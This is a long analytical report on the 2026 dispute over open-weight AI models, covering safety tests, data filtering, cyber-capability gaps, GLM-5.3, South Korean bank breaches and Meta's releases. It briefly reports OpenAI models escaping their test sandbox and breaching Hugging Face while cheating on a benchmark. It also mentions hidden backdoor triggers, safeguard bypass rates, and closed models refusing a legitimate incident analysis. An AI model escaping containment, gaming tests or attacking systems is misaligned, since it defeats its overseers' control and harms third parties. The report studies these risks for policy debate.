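By Monday several prominent investors were attacking Anthropic for not signing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic's leaders "won't stop until they kneecap open source", according to The Next Web. Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark said more mildly that open weights competed with Anthropic's business strategy.

Amodei replied that day in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". PPC Land cites an Axios report from a week earlier in which an unnamed source said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. PPC Land does not name any laboratory in its summary, and Anthropic's earlier public statements are consistent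 with Amodei's denial.

His main worry was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or extreme repression at home. Open weights have little to do with that danger. He thought the worst model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

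He was also concerned that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems, meaning they might not reliably do what their developers intend. He thought these risks could be greater with open-weight models than with closed ones, because developers can't easily restrict open-weight models, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that a ban on business use would target the wrong people, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, and said this had never been his goal.

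This is a strong argument against a ban as a way to stop terrorists and hackers. It doesn't address the risk that a Chinese developer has hidden harmful behaviour in a model that American companies install. A ban on business use would reduce that risk, at least for the companies that obey it. OpenAI had raised the risk in 2025, and Huang had just dismissed it, but Amodei did not discuss it.

He proposed three measures instead of a ban.

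| Measure | Amodei's main reason | Likely effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against smuggling | China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones | Slows Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | It lets Chinese developers get round part of the chip restrictions | Depends on how lawmakers separate it from ordinary distillation |
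| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Tests can find cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | None for less capable models, but potentially large for the most capable ones |

Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also accepted the signatories' remedy for unlawful distillation, saying it was the same as his own. According to PPC Land, he explained in a footnote that he wanted the government's help because Anthropic often identifies the fake accounts only after they have extracted a great deal.

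He rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The word "necessarily" is his, and it makes the claims easier to reject than what the signatories wrote, which was mostly more careful. However, they did write without qualification that open models strengthen defence and let many researchers develop safeguards.

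### Would his measures amount to a ban?

Two days later, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt (2026) responded in a headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He conceded that chip controls were not aimed at a business model. He objected mainly to the action against distillation, which he thought would add nothing to safety. He argued that if tests can detect a dangerous ability, it doesn't matter how the model acquired it, so the measure could only protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

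Amodei proposed the measure mainly to stop China from catching up, which a safety test can't do. The objection would be a good one if he had proposed it to prevent misuse. Masnick could more easily have questioned Amodei's claim that an authoritarian state was backing the distillation operations, since Amodei's post gives no evidence that it backed any particular developer. Anthropic also had a direct commercial reason to want action against Alibaba and Moonshot, which it had accused of distilling its models.

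Masnick also doubted the accusation about Kimi K3, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Anthropic launched it on 9 June and switched it off three days later, so customers had less than three weeks with it in total before Moonshot unveiled K3. That is too short for K3 to have learned most of its abilities from Fable 5, but long enough for a developer to collect a few hundred thousand answers and use them at the end of training, when a small amount of good data can matter a lot.

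Masnick also argued that mandatory tests can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. Amodei had already answered part of this objection by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would not help a small company that tries to publish a frontier model, which supporters of open weights want to see.

For such a company, passing the test is probably a bigger problem than the cost. A closed developer can rely on filters, monitoring and refusals to pass, but a developer that publishes the weights can't, so the model itself must lack the dangerous ability. The same rule would therefore allow a company to sell access to some models but not to publish their weights. Meta's Muse Spark, which the company rated high-risk before safeguards, might have been one of them. This would reflect a real difference in risk, but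 in practice the rule would restrict open weights at the frontier more than closed models.

Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called his statement ambiguous, while the law firm Mishcon de Reya read it as a call for something narrower than a ban. The firm's reading matches the text, but a testing rule that can block a release could still ban individual models.

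Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped that China would cooperate because it too would suffer from biological weapons. If China refused, the United States could test only the developers within its reach, which would burden American open-weight companies but not Moonshot. Or it could forbid Americans to use untested foreign models, which would be close to the ban that Amodei had called useless against bad actors.

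Critics also cited Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, but he was not responding to these proposals. Fox Business's *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* says he spoke on its channel hours before Amodei's post appeared. Karp called it "complete insanity" to restrict models for American businesses while companies abroad could keep using them. Amodei agreed with him on that point.

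Karp's objection would apply to mandatory testing if only American companies had to do it. He was less convincing when he said that Palantir could already get the best performance in the world from American open-weight models. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model older than K3, scored 53.9.

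Anthropic was less isolated on the speed of AI development. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow or pace automated AI research. Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The request does not directly concern weights, but an agreement between leading laboratories would do less to control the pace if other developers could download a frontier model and continue developing it.

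### Attackers and defenders

On the day of Amodei's reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that plan to develop and share open security technology. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* names SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines among the founders, and The Next Web counted 37 members. Nvidia wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It acknowledged that people can weaken an open model's safeguards or use it for cyberattacks, but said these risks are not unique to open systems.

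The members' best example was a break-in at Hugging Face earlier in July. During a test at OpenAI, some of the company's models escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but they refused because of their security rules. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that it could run itself, to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

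The incident supports the signatories in two ways. The attacking models were closed, so keeping their weights private had not kept them under control, and an open-weight model helped the victim, Hugging Face, when closed models refused its legitimate request. But developers of closed models could prevent such refusals by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already gives approved organisations early access to its cybersecurity models through Project Glasswing. This approach works badly, however, for a victim that needs help immediately, unless it is a large company that has already been approved.

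An earlier open letter shows that defenders don't always need weights. In June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to reverse its order against Fable 5 because it "has taken the best models away from defenders". They wanted access to a strong model, even though its weights were closed. But they could lose that access because the model was closed, which is an argument for keeping a capable open-weight model in reserve.

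Amodei's objection concerns timing as well as access. Shortly before the industry letter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it first. If both get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

Equal access to a model isn't enough when finding a flaw is much faster than repairing it everywhere. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software within a day. The software's maker needs five days to write a fix, and hospitals take another thirty to install it. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers have about a month to use the flaw. If it gives the model to the maker and the hospitals six weeks before release, most hospitals can install the fix before attackers have the model.

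This argument supports delaying a release, and it weakens with time. Once defenders have fixed the flaws a model can find, keeping it closed for their sake achieves little, and releasing it would let small organisations check their own systems. The signatories and Amodei could have agreed to give defenders early access before the weights are released, much as OpenAI had suggested to NTIA for operators of critical infrastructure, but neither side proposed this in July.

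A short delay would help much less in biology, which was Amodei's own example. He feared that a capable model could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as something to test rather than an established fact.

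### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories rely heavily on the history of software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Techdirt makes the same argument, saying that people usually fix flaws faster in open systems and that Amodei gives little evidence that AI is different.

An outsider can learn less from reading a model's weights than from reading source code. People write source code as instructions, so a reviewer can follow a web server's code line by line and find where it fails to check a password. Nobody can read weights this way, so researchers mostly have to run a model to find out what it will do.

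Tests like these leave some uncertainty even when nothing goes wrong. If testers try n randomly chosen prompts and see no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly:

3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still give a dangerous answer to 300 in every million such prompts. The calculation also assumes that later prompts resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for prompts that don't. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss that behavior. Reviewers of source code also miss faults, but they can sometimes prove that no input can trigger a particular one.

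The same limits apply to closed models, and outsiders have fewer ways to test those, so the signatories are right that publishing weights helps outside researchers. But having the weights doesn't let researchers inspect a model as thoroughly as programmers can inspect open-source code.

The comparison works less well for repairs. The signatories write that open models let many teams find and fix "vulnerabilities", but that word can refer to quite different problems.

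| Problem | Who suffers if nobody fixes it | Whether open release helps |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software that an open-weight model helps people find | Users of that software | Yes, if its maintainers can issue a patch before attackers use the flaw |
| A weakness that harms the model's own user, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page | The person or company running the copy | Mostly, because they have a reason to install a better version |
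| A dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon | People with no control over the copy | It may help researchers find the problem, but an attacker can keep the old version |

The history of open-source software is a good guide to ordinary software flaws and a fairly good one to weaknesses that harm the user. Some owners never update their programs, but they mostly put themselves and their customers at risk. That history is a poor guide to dangerous abilities because, as Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023, someone who wants to use such an ability won't install a safer version.

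The difference follows from how people use and update downloaded files, whatever anyone believes about Anthropic's motives, so Masnick was wrong to treat it as mere fear-mongering about viruses. But it matters only if a released model has an ability dangerous enough to justify giving up the benefits the signatories describe, and attackers could not easily get the same help elsewhere. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply contains a test result that would show whether both conditions hold.

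## What tests show about the disputed safety claims

Researchers have tested two claims that the industry signatories and Amodei disagreed about in July 2026: that open weights help people build safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Some results existed then, and more came out that autumn. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from a released model, so a developer can't rely on refusals. It has to show that the model would do little harm without safeguards, or find a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

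### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) details the fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, and released neither.

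OpenAI tested whether either version would reach its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices real help to make a known biological threat. It also tested whether gpt-oss could do more than existing open-weight models, a form of the marginal-risk question. It compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

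| | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology version | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on four outside tests | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Hacking version | Never better | Not tested |

The clearest gain in biology came on questions about 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online. Even the original gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on these questions. On most other biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

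Extra training on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed these failures mostly on general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning good approaches too early. That explanation was less reassuring than the scores, because developers were trying to fix those weaknesses in all their models, and a later model could become better at hacking just by improving at long tasks.

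An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching for flaws in a program on their own computer can make that many attempts, but on a bank's live systems the failed attempts would probably expose an intruder.

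OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to the OpenAI model card. The tests support that conclusion for August 2025, but most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins, and answering them correctly does not show that someone could succeed in a laboratory. A more skilled attacker with more data might also have done better. Wallace and colleagues thought developers should measure absolute risk as well as the increase from each release, because small increases can add up. They thought even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

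### Leaving the knowledge out

OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The cut had no visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further. Working mainly at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. For one model, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset. For another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

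Researchers filtered weapons-related biology out of models' training data, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, compared with 25% for guessing, so they used versions of the test that were harder to answer with such shortcuts. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered model and did about as well on other subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

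O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since their whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and none of the extra defences the researchers tried withstood every attack. They rightly point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it, but a novice may still need help understanding it, and a much more capable model might provide that help.

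These models were too weak to settle that. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1/27 as many as DeepSeek's V3, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to a vaccine laboratory. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by the software company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. The researchers added a small group of artificial neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge, but training changes mostly or only the virology group. Anthropic calls these groups removable compartments. A developer could give the full model to approved laboratories and publish a version without the virology compartment. A single training run with four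 compartments produces 16 possible versions, because each compartment can be kept or removed.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model to keep its knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and some specialised code in separate compartments that could be deleted. Deleting a compartment removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the removal held up well when they tried to train the knowledge back in. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* notes that Amodei cited the work in his July post as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

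The method also seemed to work better in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, when each was compared with a complete model of the same size. But the larger models still knew more about the deleted subject than the smaller ones did, and the danger to a possible victim depends on how much a model knows. Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the biggest model tested. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text, not how much the models could help anyone, and had not yet worked out how to turn one into an assistant. Anthropic had not used the method in its products.

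Both methods probably suit biology better than cybersecurity. Dangerous facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, but finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same programming skills as finding one to fix. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at writing software.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency, NIST. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, was worse at cyber tasks than even older American models such as GPT-5. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 then scored 32% on ExploitBench, beating GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures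 how far a model gets in building a working attack.

The British government's AISI gives other estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does the research group Epoch AI on its *Open-weight models* page. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises an earlier CAISI test.

| Tester | Models | Ability | Time behind closed models |
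|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

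AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it thinks the gap has narrowed. The testers disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found a smaller gap in hacking than in general ability for GLM-5.2, while Epoch AI found a larger gap in hacking than overall. The testers use different tests and compare different models, so a two-month difference between their estimates means little.

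Developers' own scores can make a model look better than outside tests do. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

An open-weight model that lags a closed one by six months could still be the best model criminals can use freely, because the closed model's developer may have restricted access or blocked their requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, which The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI was less harsh and called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security mixed.

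### GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights would take up 320 GB and fit on one server with eight 80 GB chips. Hyperstack needed 32 such chips to run Kimi K3.

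On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete, working attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

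Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI had assessed the model's abilities separately. The figures on safeguards matter most for casual misuse and for people using a hosted copy, because a skilled attacker with the weights could have removed even much better safeguards.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though behind the leading models. Counting a single success is a generous standard when a tester allows several attempts, but it is realistic for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and doesn't mind being noticed.

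Epoch AI's test, published on 29 October, is the most directly relevant to Amodei's argument about timing. Firefox is open-source, and its developers can publish a security fix in the code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing the fix therefore helped the attacker find the flaw while most users were still exposed. Closed models may be able to do the same, and Epoch did not show that criminals were doing it. Software makers can ship fixes sooner, but that does not protect users who are slow to install them.

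### The breaches in South Korea

News of a series of hacks at South Korean banks emerged on 30 September. A week later, President Lee Jae Myung said AI agents seemed to have carried out at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank said the attack had affected about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. By 14 October, the Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

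Investigators of the attacks on South Korean banks found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool for testing a system's defences. It can automate the search for weaknesses and plan a route through them (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The American security company CrowdStrike concluded that an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, had combined ARTEX with large language models. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) links the attacks to two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also to Grok 4.6 and Claude Code, which are closed.

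That mixture makes the breaches poor evidence for either side. If the hacker used all four, the controls on closed systems did not stop a criminal from using them, and the open-weight models may have done work that the closed ones refused. CrowdStrike's finding doesn't show how much each model contributed, or whether the hacker ran downloaded weights or rented access. Weak security played a part too. Regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October, and a skilled person might have broken into some of those without AI. The breaches are good evidence that criminals had begun to use AI agents against banks, about a month after Zhipu was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

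### What defenders and researchers have gained

Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan other people's code.

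Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a larger total. Trusted organisations used a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic announced the model about five months before it published its tests of GLM-5.3, and says the limited release gave defenders a head start. The two totals aren't comparable, because they depend on how much code each group searched and what it counted as a flaw, and neither measures how many flaws were fixed. But Glasswing shows that defenders can make great use of a model without its weights if its developer gives them access.

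The best evidence that defenders sometimes need the weights is still the July break-in at Hugging Face, when closed models refused to help and GLM-5.2 did the work. A small bank outside Glasswing could run GLM-5.3 on its own code without showing it to anyone. The bank would still need people to fix any flaws the model found, and many of the South Korean firms had not kept up with ordinary security.

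Researchers have benefited more clearly from open weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 to compile their keyword list, and published their own models so that others could study how a model that lacks knowledge differs from one that refuses to share it. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI all examined GLM-5.3 within about two months of its planned release. The industry letter promised this kind of outside scrutiny, and it produced useful warnings.

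### Why the same delay is worth less in biology

Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but it would achieve little against a new virus if Amodei is right that defence would take years.

Open-weight models are probably close behind closed ones in biology too. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High in biology and thought it needed extra safeguards. GLM-5.2 came out eleven months later and matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on CAISI's overall measure. An overall score is not a biology test, but these results make it likely that anyone can now download a model about as capable in biology as ChatGPT Agent.

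This is a good reason to develop filtering and removable compartments, since they don't depend on defenders finishing first, but it doesn't yet show how much danger the released models add. None of these studies had novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. That would come much closer to measuring the added danger than another set of written questions.

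## August to December 2026: Meta's return and Washington's response

Meta signed the industry letter in July 2026 while keeping the weights of its two newest models private. On 10 August it began publishing weights again with a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Mark Zuckerberg explained his thinking the same day in a 6,500-word essay that expanded on *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), his Wall Street Journal opinion piece of 28 July.

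Officials and members of Congress in Washington put forward narrower measures instead of the ban on Chinese models that start-ups had feared in July. Most of these measures were still proposals in early December.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Glimmer, a model with 29.6 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that this is more permissive than any Llama licence, since Meta dropped the limit on very large companies and the list of banned uses. The smallest file, with parameters rounded to about 4 bits each, is 16.8 GB and fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Meta reports that this rounding lowers average accuracy by 1%.

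According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer is one model, distilled from Muse Spark, the closed model that Meta launched in April. Meta considers Glimmer generally less capable than Muse Spark. Press accounts differed on how the two relate. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (2026) described Glimmer as a family of models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called Glimmer and Muse Spark the largest American open-source models, which can't be true of Glimmer because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about four times its size.

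Meta compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size on 12 tests of coding and completing tasks with software tools. Glimmer beat Google's Gemma4-31B on all 12 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on seven. If those results are accurate, an American company with modest needs no longer had to choose a Chinese model for its quality.

Glimmer's release probably added little danger. Gemma4-31B, which anyone could already download, scored higher than Glimmer on three of the chemical and biological tests that Meta reports. Meta did not run separate assessments for hacking or loss of control. It inferred that these risks were moderate or lower because Glimmer is weaker than the first Muse Spark.

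Meta also gave up little money. Patience argues that Meta was never going to earn much from selling access to a model of this size when Gemma and Qwen were free. The larger loss is information. Meta offers API customers a discount if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers, but it learns nothing from people who run Glimmer on their own computers.

Patience also stresses the timing. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August with closed weights and no mention of opening them, and a change of strategy within five days looked to him like a reaction to something. The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 may have been a reaction, but Glimmer can't have been, because it must have taken much longer than five days to train and test. Meta had also said in April that it hoped to open later Muse models.

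### The Muse Spark weights arrive in October

Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would open Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". Meta published the weights just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. Meta gave it extra safety training before release, so the public weights differ from those of the model it had been selling.

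In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta advertised that the model runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 GB, so they need both machines. Generating each token then requires reading about 42 GB of weights. Each machine's memory delivers 1.2 TB a second, so if the machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, but a company with many users would need a data centre or one of the hosts that offered the model from the first day.

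The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta wrote its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free. Chen (2026) called the release a reversal "with conditions" in a headline.

Meta was also no longer giving away its best model. Three days earlier it had announced Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights. Meta now also sells access to Muse Spark 1.3 through its API. Its approach was therefore roughly the same as OpenAI's and Google's, although the model it gave away was far larger than gpt-oss or Gemma.

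Meta did not explain in its announcement how Muse Spark Open could be released safely without user monitoring, which was the most difficult safety question. It had lowered its risk rating for the original Muse Spark partly because it could monitor users, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. Nor did it mention any attempt to train the safeguards away, a test OpenAI had run on gpt-oss. Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The added risk may still be modest, since Kimi K3 had been public since July. But people could download the weights before they could read the full report, and Meta can't withdraw the weights if the report reveals a problem.

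### Zuckerberg's case for spreading power

In the August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg bases safety on what he calls a balance of power. He argues that people want conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, however carefully its developer trained it. Societies have dealt with such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everybody.

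For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He says the same of hacking. A lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair every system.

The lawyer example works because both sides appear before the same judge, under the same rules, and each gets a chance to answer the other. Hackers don't give their targets that chance, and Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an attacker with an open-weight model can exploit a flaw before most users have installed the fix. The example fits biology even less well, because one person's AI assistant can't cancel out a virus that somebody else has released.

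Zuckerberg treats biology separately and asks for humility. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. It may also be that few people who wanted to make them had the skill, which a capable model might supply. He would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but an open-weight model behind the first such example would already be on many people's computers. His case is stronger when he asks the government to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which would help whether the model is open or closed.

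He also wants a balance that favours individuals over institutions, which is in tension with his answer to crime, that police, soldiers and other defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against. He tries to reconcile the two by proposing that everyone have access to similar models, while defenders run them on far more computers and sometimes have better models. That is a reasonable arrangement for a free society, but it depends on institutions staying stronger than individuals. It is also close to what he argued in 2024.

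Most of the argument supports wide access, which doesn't require publishing weights. Much of the essay describes personal agents that Meta would run itself and offer free to billions of people. Patience similarly argues that distributing weights and building an assistant for WhatsApp users are largely separate strategies. Published weights add protection against a shutdown like that of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

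Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This is a serious worry about models that nobody outside the company can use, but a much weaker objection to selling access to a closed model, which Meta also does.

### How the three letters differ

In 2024 Zuckerberg presented openness as the way forward for the whole industry and said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. In 2025 he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In 2026 he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". His only stated reason for the timing was that Meta's new AI division was "up and running". By writing "some", he left Meta as free to withhold a model as he had in 2025.

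His safety argument changed more. In 2024 he relied mainly on outsiders finding and fixing a model's faults, as programmers do with Linux. In 2026 he still makes that comparison, but only for hacking, and he bases his general case on competition between many people and many AI systems. The new argument doesn't assume that models can be patched after people download them, but it makes a bigger assumption, that the competitors will hold each other in check before one of them does something irreversible.

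The "novel safety concerns" about superintelligence raised in the 2025 letter remain. Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is more than most rivals offer, and he invited them to copy it. He also acknowledged that he controls the company, which limits how far its directors can resist him. Patience thinks the test will come when a frontier model is considered for release, and that question was still open for Muse Wonder in October.

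### What Zuckerberg asked of the government

Zuckerberg said that American developers face "many additional restrictions on training data" that foreign ones do not, and asked the government to reduce them. He didn't name the restrictions, but he probably meant copyright. Looser copyright rules would help closed models as much as open ones, so the request has little to do with releasing weights.

On distillation, he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This goes further than the July letter that Meta signed, which asked for targeted measures against unlawful extraction. Read literally, his principle would allow a Chinese developer to learn from Claude's answers after collecting them through thousands of fake accounts. Meta's own early Llama licences conflicted with it. Patience notes that Meta has a commercial interest here, because it made Glimmer by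 distillation. But Meta distilled its own model, which nobody had proposed to forbid. A company that is behind its competitors has more to gain from being allowed to learn from their models.

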